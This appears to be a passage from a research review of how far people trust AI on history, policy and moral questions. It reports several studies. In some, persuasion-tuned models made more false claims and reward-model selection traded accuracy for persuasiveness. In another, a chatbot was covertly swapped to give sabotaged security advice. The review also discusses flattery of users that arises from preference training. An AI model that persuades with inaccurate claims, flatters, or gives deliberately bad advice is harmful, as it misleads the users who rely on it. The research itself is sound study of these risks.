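Whether the new party was necessary depends on what would have happened without it. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was leading lawsuits in the state in the 1940s and might have opened the primaries through the courts alone. The new party may instead have created the pressure that made the lawsuit succeed, and no document can settle which is true. One student answered "Yes", one described the exclusion of Black voters, and one wrote "Not necessary, but effective."

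The surviving papers also limit what historians can find out. McCray's collection contains what McCray wrote, received and kept, so it probably has much less from Black South Carolinians who thought a separate party was a mistake. A chatbot that searched only this collection could quote every document accurately and still give a one-sided answer.

### Scores from 28% to 97%

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) turns the Seshat Global History Databank into a test for language models. The databank records whether more than 600 past societies, mostly from between the Neolithic period and the Industrial Revolution, had features such as writing or law courts. Each question names a society, a period and a feature. The model must say whether the feature was present or absent, and whether the evidence shows this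 directly or experts only infer it from indirect evidence.

Almost half of the correct answers are "present", so Hauser and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{\text{questions with answer } k \text{ that the model got right}}{\text{all questions with answer } k}$$

A model that always answers "present" gets 25%. The best of the seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, got 46%, although it had scored 95.8% on a multiple-choice test of high school world history. It did worst on Oceania (38%) and Sub-Saharan Africa (43%), and best on Latin America (49%). It also did better on 8000 to 6000 BCE (55%) than on 1500 to 2000 CE (39%). Part of that difference may be statistical, because guessing may score higher in the earliest periods. In the oldest period, two models scored exactly 33.3%, which is what a model gets by always giving the same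 answer when only three of the four answers occur.

All seven models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry on the test, *HiST-LLM*, also lists seven models. Newer tests with other questions give very different estimates of what models can do.

Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the Polish school-leaving exam in history from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.6% and 96.2%, while the average student scored 44.1%. The other six models scored 2.3 to 10.8 points lower on Polish history than on world history, but the gap was negligible for the top two. Models' weakness on the history of less-studied regions may therefore be fading, at least at school level. The exam papers and answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training,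 though scores varied only modestly from year to year.

The models failed some questions that most historians would find easy. One exam question required putting source texts in chronological order. Six of the eight models got it wrong on every attempt because they compared what the texts described instead of identifying who wrote them and when.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Historians wrote 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for 1,300 years, and 10,891 criteria for marking the answers. The best of 18 models scored 28%, and Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier version of a model that got 96% on the Polish exam, scored 27%. Much of the difference comes from the marking, which used an average of 27 criteria per question, so a correct but short answer would miss most of the points.

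Gao and colleagues also gave questions to about 20 history professors and doctoral students. Historians who could consult books did far better than the models at explaining terms and stating facts. The best models were competitive with them on historical reasoning, and on writing an essay as an examination candidate of the time would have. The models therefore compared better with the historians on interpretation than on facts. An obscure fact is hard to bluff, whereas a well-organised argument can earn points even when it isn't especially good.

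The models were worst at reconciling conflicting views, where most met between 2% and 12% of the criteria, but those percentages are rough because only 97 of the 10,891 criteria covered this skill. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, applied the criteria. Its scores correlated well with the historians' (0.77), but it was also one of the 18 models tested and came second.

Gao and colleagues' results also give some evidence on whether skills from checkable work carry over to history. Developers teach models to reason at length largely on mathematics and code. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, found that nobody had systematically tested whether such reasoning helps with history. Gao and colleagues ran three models with and without it, and it helped little or not at all. GPT-5.2 rose from 11.1% to 14.1%, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 26.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 18.8% to 18.7%. The comparison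 doesn't show what effect the training had, because both versions of each model had much the same training.

### Questions without a key

Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks. Scores fell sharply when the questions changed from ones that models might have seen in training to new ones, from Western to global history, and from multiple choice to open answers. Open answers still have to be marked against something. Gao and colleagues excluded questions that were too contested for stable criteria. *HistoRAG* (2026) describes a test of 516 questions for a local history archive. Questions written from the archive's volumes were kept only if a second model could answer them from the chosen passages alone. The question about McCray's party would fail both filters.

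*Preserving Historical Truth* measures how often models repeat revisionist accounts of 500 contested events from 45 countries. It pairs each event with one factual and one revisionist narrative. This pairing works for the denial of a massacre, but not for a dispute in which both sides accept the same facts.

The Polish exam comes closest to testing interpretation, because an essay counts for 15 of its 60 points. Some essay topics stated a thesis that the examiners expected students to argue against, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the thesis in two-thirds of these cases. Across the models, essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 points and those that argued the right side averaged 14.69. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the essay marks reward fluency more than historical thinking. If the marking ignores which side a student takes, a high mark is no evidence that the conclusion is right,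 though one could defend such a scheme because historians disagree too.

### Lighthouse

The students' answers about McCray come from the development of Lighthouse, a chatbot for the University of South Carolina's civil rights archives. It is meant to give readers the evidence along with the answer. Part of it is a set of stored answers:

$$D_E=\{(q_i,\,a_i,\,s_i)\}$$

Here q is a question, a is an answer that experts have written or reviewed, and s is its source. If a user's question matches a stored one, a rule-based program can return the experts' answer with its source, which the user can open. For other questions, Lighthouse can use a language model. The hybrid version rates a question's risk using a list of sensitive words and estimates how reliable the model's draft is. If the risk is high or the draft looks doubtful, it uses the rule-based program instead. The model in this version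 was Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model not trained on McCray's papers. Only the stored answers therefore come with a link to the archive.

For interpretive questions, three graduate students answer independently, a historian merges their answers, and another expert grades the result. On McCray's party, the merged short answer was "Yes, it was essential to increasing Black political participation in South Carolina." It no longer included the view that the party was effective but unnecessary. The expert gave it 3 out of 5 for accuracy and 1 for comprehensiveness. A longer version got 5 and 4, but it also called the party necessary. Aydin and colleagues note that historians expect to see several perspectives, and they leave support for multiple perspectives to future work.

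They tested several versions of Lighthouse on 50 factual and 10 interpretive questions by measuring how closely each answer's text resembled the reference answer. One of their six measures is Jaccard similarity, the share of words that two texts have in common:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A is the set of words in the answer and B the set in the reference. If a chatbot replied, "No, it was not essential to increasing Black political participation in South Carolina," it would score 0.79 despite contradicting the reference, because the two answers share 11 of their 14 different words. The reply "Yes. Black citizens could not vote in the state party's primaries" agrees with the reference but would score 0.15. Not all the other measures are this crude, but Aydin and colleagues warn that differences in style can affect the scores more than content does. For the interpretive questions, they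 also used the short reference answers, the kind their expert had found too short to be useful.

The rule-based version did best on the factual questions, which is unsurprising because Aydin and colleagues built it from the test questions. The results are weak evidence of performance on questions that nobody anticipated, and no study has included users yet.

A source link helps a great deal in checking a date or a quotation, but much less in checking a judgement. A letter in which McCray called the party necessary would show only that McCray thought so. Links may also make people too trusting. Aydin and colleagues cite a finding by Ding and colleagues (2025) that even random citations increase trust in a chatbot's answer.

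Aydin and colleagues were more cautious with the documents themselves. Newer AI models transcribed the handwritten papers fluently but were less reliable with the names of people, organisations and places. The team preferred missing information to invented information, so it kept an older program's transcripts. Removing duplicates and unreadable text then cut the collection by about 16%. Handwritten letters are the most likely to be missing from what the chatbot learned.

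### Accurate summaries that shift opinions

An AI summary can affect what readers think about the past without containing any errors. In 2024 a team at Yale and Rutgers had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some participants read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote either by default or with instructions to take a liberal or a conservative view.

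In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), people who read an AI summary answered more factual questions correctly than people who read Wikipedia. The gap was 0.48 standard deviations for the default summaries, so a random reader of one would outscore a random Wikipedia reader about 63% of the time. Telling people that AI had written the text made no significant difference.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the later opinions of apparently the same participants on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The last column below is a rough conversion of the paper's effect sizes.

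| Summary | Average opinion | Chance that a random reader is more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | 50% |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 54% |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 58% |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | 46% |

The default summary matters most here, because nobody had asked for a slant, but its effect is the least certain. Shu and colleagues found no clear effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analysed each group separately, and a further analysis moderately supported there being none. Wikipedia isn't neutral either, so the experiment shows that the two texts differ but not which is fairer. Both events were protests by the left, although GPT-4o also leaned liberal in summaries of other events, including anti-union protests. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects modest but suggests that they could compound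 for people who often use chatbots for facts. That is plausible, but the participants read only two summaries.

The summaries were factually accurate, so readers who checked every date and name would have found no errors. The slant came from emphasis and framing, which are easier to notice by reading another account of the same event.

Omissions are just as hard to see. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* describes a test in which the historian Jan Burzlaff asked ChatGPT to summarise survivors' testimony. The summary left out Luisa D.'s memory, from when she was seven, of her mother cutting her own finger to give her dying child drops of blood. This is one example, and any summary leaves things out, but a reader who saw only the summary couldn't have known to look for this detail.

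No study seems to have measured whether readers check AI-written history. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment on chatbot answers, 63 of 199 people never opened an ordinary website. Karell and colleagues mention that Wikipedia has reported a substantial drop in traffic and blamed generative AI. Fewer people may therefore be reading the Wikipedia articles behind AI summaries, though many of those who stopped visiting may never have checked anything.

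### A reputation for reasoning

Historians can test a model on subjects they know. In Res Obscura's *The leading AI models are now good historians*, from January 2025, the historian Benjamin Breen tried OpenAI's o1 on a strange 18th-century medical text because it was reputed to be the best model for reasoning, and it lived up to that reputation. GPT-4o also suggested relevant books that Breen hadn't considered, whereas a year earlier ChatGPT had invented some of its recommendations. People ought to transfer trust this way, by treating a model's general reputation as a reason to test it and basing their trust on the results.

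Breen still found the models' interpretations predictable and, in a passage Willison quotes, called the models machines for finding "the median viewpoint". The median view of McCray's party is a reasonable place to start. Someone who knows the subject will notice when the minority view is missing, but most people who ask won't.

There is hardly any evidence on whether those people trust AI on history because of its success elsewhere. In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, people expected an AI's scores on art history and mathematics to rise and fall together more than a person's would, but the questions were factual. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people on current issues, the effect of the summaries varied with people's general trust in AI. The researchers measured that trust without trying to change it, so they couldn't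 tell where it came from. The Yale and Rutgers experiment took place in 2024, before any of the famous proofs, so they can't explain its results.

Researchers could repeat that experiment and first give a random half of the participants a news story about Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If the story doubled the shift from the default summary, detecting the difference reliably would take about 6,400 people, more than three times the original number.

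## Policy: advice against the experts

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often asked AI chatbots for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes the questions he gave as examples: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" PC Gamer named ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat among the chatbots he used, and ran the story under the complaint "We didn't vote for ChatGPT". In the same story, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, warned that relying on AI for simple things breeds overconfidence in it.

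Dignum was describing trust transfer, and Kristersson's two questions show how it could happen. An aide can look up what other countries have done, but whether Sweden should do the opposite is a matter of judgement. Someone who keeps getting good answers to the first kind of question may start acting on answers to the second. Asking for a second opinion isn't over-deference in itself, and whether Kristersson deferred too much depends on what he did with the answers, which outsiders can't see.

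### What a council can look up

Most policy decisions mix facts that someone can check with forecasts and priorities that nobody can. Take an invented town that is thinking of building a flood barrier. The barrier is worth the money if V is above zero in

$$V = T\,p\,D - w\,C$$

where T is the number of years the barrier will last, p is the yearly chance of a serious flood that it would stop, D is the damage such a flood does, and C is the cost. The weight w is how much a pound taken from other public services matters compared with a pound of flood damage.

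The council can check C against builders' bids and D against insurance records, and its lawyers can say whether the town may legally borrow the money. The chance of a flood, p, is a forecast, and records of past floods are a poor guide to it if the climate is changing. The council cannot check w against any records.

Suppose the barrier costs £40 million and lasts 20 years, and a serious flood does £200 million of damage. If the chance of a serious flood is 1% a year and the council counts every pound equally, the expected damage avoided is 20 × 0.01 × 200 = £40 million, so the barrier breaks even. If the chance is 2%, the barrier avoids £40 million more damage than it costs. But if the money would come from services for the town's poorest residents, and the council counts each pound taken from them as two, the barrier only breaks even again. So a chatbot can get the barrier's cost and the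 flood damage exactly right without settling whether to build it, because the decision also depends on the chance of a flood and on how much weight the council gives to the people who lose services.

Advice rarely comes with these parts labelled. "The barrier will pay for itself within 20 years" includes a forecast, though it sounds like arithmetic.

### A budget that experts recommended

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested what people do when a chatbot disagrees with experts about a public budget. The final sample was 407 people in Britain. They read about Harborview, a fictional city with worsening floods, and StormShield, a proposed system of automatic barriers. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the recommended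 budget unchanged and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

Participants then talked to an assistant, introduced as a chatbot familiar with the project. The researchers had instructed it to argue, from a fixed list of points, that the experts exaggerated the risks and that the budget was too high. It wasn't allowed to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts, but it ended each answer by encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget. Afterwards, participants decided again.

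The assistant came in four versions, in a 2×2 design. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. Its explanations were either general or tailored, with analogies from the participant's own job, studies or hobbies. The arguments were the same in every version.

| Assistant | Confidence in experts before | After | Fall | Approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
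| Neutral, general | 66.5 | 55.0 | 11.5 | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Neutral, tailored | 67.3 | 62.9 | 4.4 | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm, general | 66.6 | 62.6 | 4.0 | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm, tailored | 68.7 | 60.5 | 8.2 | 44 of 78 (56%) |
| All | 67.2 | 60.2 | 7.0 | 166 of 291 (57%) |

The share of participants who approved the budget fell from 71% to 33%. Only 11 of the 116 people who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

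Confidence in the experts fell by only 7 points, while support for their budget more than halved. The wording of the question probably explains some of this difference. The choice was whether to approve the budget as it was, so someone who still thought the experts competent but now thought their figure a little high had to vote no.

The plainest assistant reduced confidence the most. With W = 1 for a warm tone and C = 1 for tailoring, the four averages fit

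$$\text{fall} = 11.5 - 7.5\,W - 7.1\,C + 11.3\,W C$$

so each feature weakened the assistant's effect when used alone, and the two together restored most of it. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may have seemed cold but competent, and that personal references may suit a warm assistant and jar in a neutral one, though they tested neither idea. The pattern is shaky. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, the last coefficient could be anything from about 2 to 21. The same researchers' earlier experiment also gave a different picture of warmth, since there it roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answer. Neither feature had a detectable effect on the decision itself, which is the more important result for policy.

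Trust explains less than one might expect. Neither tone nor tailoring changed how honest and unbiased participants rated the assistant ("competent trust") or how comfortable they felt relying on it ("emotional trust"). Each extra point of competent trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a 3.5-point larger fall in confidence in the experts, and each extra point of emotional trust with a 2.9-point smaller fall. These opposite effects may be unstable, because people who gave a high rating on one scale usually did so on the other. Only competent trust predicted the final decision. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have called the assistant honest because they had just taken its side.

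People who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant as less trustworthy but were more likely to reject the budget after talking to it. Knowledge of AI also did not protect people from high expectations in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

Yazan and colleagues' design can't establish their conclusion that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The experts gave a written assessment first and had no chance to reply, while the assistant spoke last and answered questions. A human critic with the same arguments and the last word might have persuaded just as many people, but the study had no group to test this. The researchers also made sure that neither side was right, so the changed votes show influence but can't be counted as mistakes, since a participant who found the counterarguments good had reason to switch.

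### More claims, more persuasion

Researchers have measured whether the claims AI models use to change people's political views are true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes a study in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, each instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. A model with web search judged the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

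Packing the conversation with facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Techniques from political psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the bare instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

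Many of these claims were false. Overall 81% counted as accurate, but GPT-4o's share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use the fact-heavy strategy. Other changes to the models also affected persuasion and accuracy:

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more drafts | +2.3 | −2.2 |
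| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| An instruction to invent information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The persuasion does not seem to have come from the falsehoods. Instructing the model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims persuaded better once they allowed for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pressed for more and more evidence runs out of good evidence. The most persuasive set-up they could identify made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

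The reward model in the table resembles those developers use to train models on tasks where no checker exists. It scored replies by how much they would shift someone's opinion, and the replies became less accurate even though nobody had asked for falsehoods.

Later work has tested stronger models and opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In conversations about British policy, AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Limited to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

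Listeners didn't notice which claims were wrong. The share of false claims had almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) to whether people felt that the other side had lied or made things up, and false claims were as closely linked as true ones to a feeling of having learned a lot. The researchers offer three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If the last explanation is right, people would be transferring trust within a single conversation, from many facts that sound checkable to a conclusion that can't be checked.

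However, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later.

The advantage of making many factual claims also depends on the model, and some models can persuade in other ways. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. The models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. On tuition, they raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. Telling the models to argue with information made no overall difference. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. In the conversations the researchers analysed, naming sources and numbers had no clear link with persuasion, while urging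 people to take a concrete action had a strong one.

In all these experiments, the model had instructions to persuade. A minister who asks a chatbot about a tariff gives no such instruction and may get a far more balanced answer. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot is meant to persuade them reduced its effect, but nobody told the participants in the Harborview experiment that the assistant was instructed to argue one side.

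### Good directions and bad advice

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, watched people act on advice that was definitely bad. They told 15 people, none of them security professionals, that they were testing a new cybersecurity chatbot for a company's home workers. Each person used it to set up a Windows laptop in five tasks, done in varying order, which covered passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, encryption and the screen lock. For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a model trained to give sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly swapped in a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four letters, running several antivirus programs at once, or having no screen lock.

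Participants did notice problems. The researchers classed them as distrusting the chatbot in 17 of 28 cases after bad advice, compared with 8 of 42 after good advice. Yet they finished 16 of the 30 sabotaged tasks by following the bad advice. (The paper also counts eight people who followed all of it and four who followed some, which would normally make 20 tasks, so the exact total is unclear.)

No participant realized that the chatbot had been compromised, and how they acted on their suspicions depended mostly on whether they had other information to rely on. One knew enough about passwords to ignore the three-letter suggestion. Several thought it absurd to switch off the screen lock and kept it on. Another kept asking for reasons to believe the password advice, got no good ones, and then combined the name of a person they knew with their pet's name. A participant with no experience of firewalls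 followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another guessed that the chatbot had given bad screen lock advice because it was just trying to "maximize the time" and had forgotten about security.

Some people who rejected the advice not to encrypt the laptop then asked the same chatbot how to encrypt it. It told them correctly, because the researchers had trained both models to give accurate directions around Windows. One participant refused the chatbot's advice to disable the screen lock but still rated the chatbot higher than on the previous task, apparently because it had pointed to the right place in the settings. People trusted the models less in the pilot study, where the models sometimes said a button was on the wrong side of the screen. Lit and colleagues conclude that participants seemed to confuse accurate directions with trustworthy advice.

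This is close to the transfer that Dignum warned about. Anyone can see whether a button is where the chatbot said it would be, and seeing it there made some people think better of advice they couldn't judge. But the evidence is only a handful of remarks and ratings from 15 people. The researchers did not randomly vary the accuracy of the directions, and everyone got good advice first, so we can't tell whether three good answers made people more willing to accept the bad ones.

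With only 15 participants, the study's estimates are imprecise. Twelve of the 15 followed at least some of the bad advice, but the true share among similar people could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Each piece of bad advice reached only six people. Five of the six who got the screen lock advice distrusted it, compared with two of the six who got the antivirus advice, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The setting also limited what participants could do. They had no internet access, the task instructions told them to use the chatbot's advice, and a researcher was present. The study shows that people can doubt advice and take it anyway, but not how often they would do so at home with a search engine.

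### What correct facts are worth

An adviser who gets the checkable part of a policy question right has given some evidence about the rest. How much depends on how often a *bad* adviser would get the same facts right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good forecasters state costs and laws correctly 98% of the time and poor forecasters 90% of the time, because such facts are easy to look up. Five correct facts then multiply the odds that the adviser is a good forecaster by

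$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.90}\right)^5 \approx 1.5$$

and a single wrong one multiplies them by 0.02/0.10, or a fifth. Someone who starts at 50% should move to about 60% after five correct facts, and to 17% after one error.

A chatbot's factual mistakes are much better evidence about the quality of its advice than its correct answers are. Correct answers are weaker evidence when the facts are easy to find, and a chatbot that can search the web finds most facts easily. If it correctly tells someone where a Windows setting is, that is almost no evidence that its advice on whether to change the setting is good. But if it makes an error about last year's budget, that is a good reason to doubt a forecast built on it.

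People seem to adjust their trust in an AI assistant to its record if they find out about its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for a set answer. Before the last question, the assistant had been right every time for some participants and wrong every time for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Reliance tended to start high and drop after errors, so a good record mainly preserved trust that people already had.

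Without the correct answers, there was no longer a reliable difference between the two assistants. The one that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. Students got the questions right only about half the time, so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Most people asked about a tariff also know little about the subject, and they may wait years to find out which answer was right.

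So a policy adviser's mistakes could show up in time mainly in the checkable facts. But people in the persuasion experiments couldn't pick out the false claims during the conversation, and looking up 22 claims after a nine-minute chat is a lot of work for someone with no professional duty to check them.

The calculation can't be done for w, the weight on other people's losses, because there are no good and bad forecasters of w to tell apart. A model might correctly state the cost of the barrier and the damage from past floods, then conclude that the barrier isn't worth it. That conclusion depends on a value for w, which may not appear in the answer.

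## Values: AI as a moral adviser

Some questions come down almost entirely to choosing a weight like w in the flood barrier calculation. Suppose you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then a stranger online offers $300. You know every fact that matters and only have to decide how much the promise counts against the extra $100. No record or forecast will ever show that a chatbot's answer was wrong, so someone who relies on it too much can't learn from experience to rely on it less.

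Experiments on moral advice from AI seem to contradict each other. People follow the advice and rate it highly, but they also say they distrust AI as a moral adviser.

### Advice that moves people

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 Americans and asked about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, you can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, you can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge onto the track.

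Participants tended to agree with the advice, whether they believed it came from ChatGPT or from an unnamed "moral advisor". Most people normally refuse to push the stranger, but most participants approved when the advice favoured pushing. Although 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice, the judgements they thought they would have made also matched the advice they had read.

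As planned, Krügel and colleagues counted only the 767 people who could later name both the adviser and the advice. These were probably the most attentive readers, so the effect on everyone may be smaller. In the bridge dilemma, the advice also seemed to have somewhat less influence when people knew it came from ChatGPT, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports an experiment in which 189 British adults considered six everyday dilemmas. They read four-sentence advice, written by GPT-4o, that favoured either the selfish or the generous option, and they believed the author was either ChatGPT or a philosopher called Frederick Shields. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read generous advice. The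 supposed author made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as slightly more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100).

A bachelor's thesis from Leiden measured how far people move towards a chatbot's advice. Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I’m a Chatbot*, asked 108 people to answer four dilemmas on a scale from 0 to 100. One was whether a junior accountant should report a mentor who has been misstating expenses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an answer roughly 15 to 20 points from each person's own, and they could discuss it before answering again. The measure was the weight of advice:

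$$\text{WOA}=\frac{\text{second answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{first answer}}$$

Participants gave the chatbot's advice an average weight of about 0.2, equivalent to moving from 40 to 44 after it recommended 60. Most answers changed little, while a much smaller group moved all the way to the chatbot's recommendation. The average weight was about zero on the question of how to divide an inheritance, where the chatbot argued against most participants' views.

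Oleksa expected people to conform more to a caring chatbot. Average conformity was 0.26 for the caring version, 0.19 for a neutral one and 0.14 for one that treated the dilemma as a shared problem, but chance could easily produce such differences (p = 0.25). Participants didn't perceive the caring version as any warmer, and with about 36 people per version, the study could have detected only a large effect.

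### High ratings and low trust

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about as nuanced.

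In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral judgements written by GPT-4 and by university undergraduates, without knowing which came from GPT-4. GPT-4's judgements again received higher ratings, though the undergraduates were weaker competition. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to writing style.

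Without an answer key, though, a rating of "correct" records only that the reader agreed with the answer or found it convincing.

By contrast, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found in four studies with 2,604 people that they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Trust was lowest when the adviser gave utilitarian advice, which recommends whatever produces the best total outcome, even if that means sacrificing someone. People also distrusted humans who reasoned this way, but they expected it of AI. Participants who agreed with an AI's decision still expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human. So agreeing with one of the AI's answers gave people little confidence in its next one, even within the same subject.

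In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

### What people know when they judge

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) comes closest to explaining the conflict. The study used 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column and advice from GPT-4, which was given one of Appiah's replies as a style example. Each of the 642 participants saw five dilemmas under one of three conditions.

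| What people saw | Question | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI? | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | Which is more useful? | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | Which is more useful? | 53.7% |

The last two rows differ only in whether people knew the source, so knowing it lowered the AI's figure by about 7 points. The much larger gap between the first two rows is harder to interpret because the question also changed. Someone can find a chatbot's letter more useful and still prefer to take their own problems to a person. In a pilot, 11 ethics scholars and clergy also chose the AI's advice slightly more often than Appiah's (55.5%), but with so few experts this could be chance.

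People who dislike the idea of moral advice from a machine may still like the advice when they read it. Their trust also seems to have little to do with whether the advice influences them. Landes and colleagues showed this most clearly by giving an AI a terrible record.

In the second study, 490 people tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI on problems of their own choosing. It gave half of them sensible replies and the other half replies that were often absurd, such as recommending interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the good version 38 and the bad one −33. Everyone then read the same normal advice on a dilemma they had already answered, such as the one about the laptop.

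The bad version of AdviceAI influenced people about as much as the good one. Selfish and generous advice from the good version pushed answers about 24 points apart, and the gap was slightly larger for the bad version. Given the margin of error, the bad record is unlikely to have reduced AdviceAI's influence by more than about a fifth. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) likewise reports, from two studies with 1,925 people, that those whom ChatGPT influenced more didn't trust AI more.

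This counts against the idea that users will correct their reliance on a model as they learn what it is like. But it also suggests that an excellent record in writing proofs could raise people's trust in a model's moral judgement without making them much more likely to follow its advice.

### Why models flatter

A tendency to please the user could also do the most damage in moral advice, because a chatbot usually hears only one side of a quarrel. Queen and Zou found that current models, more than older ones, praise what the user likes.

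The usual explanation is preference training, because a reward model picks up even a slight taste among raters for responses that take the user's side. With the drift penalty β from the formula for preference training, the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving response 1 instead of response 2 by

$$e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

where r₁ and r₂ are their scores. Suppose people prefer the response that agrees with the user 55% of the time. Its lead in score is then ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4, and a model that used to agree half the time ends up agreeing 88% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the habit in the model can still end up much stronger than the taste that produced it.

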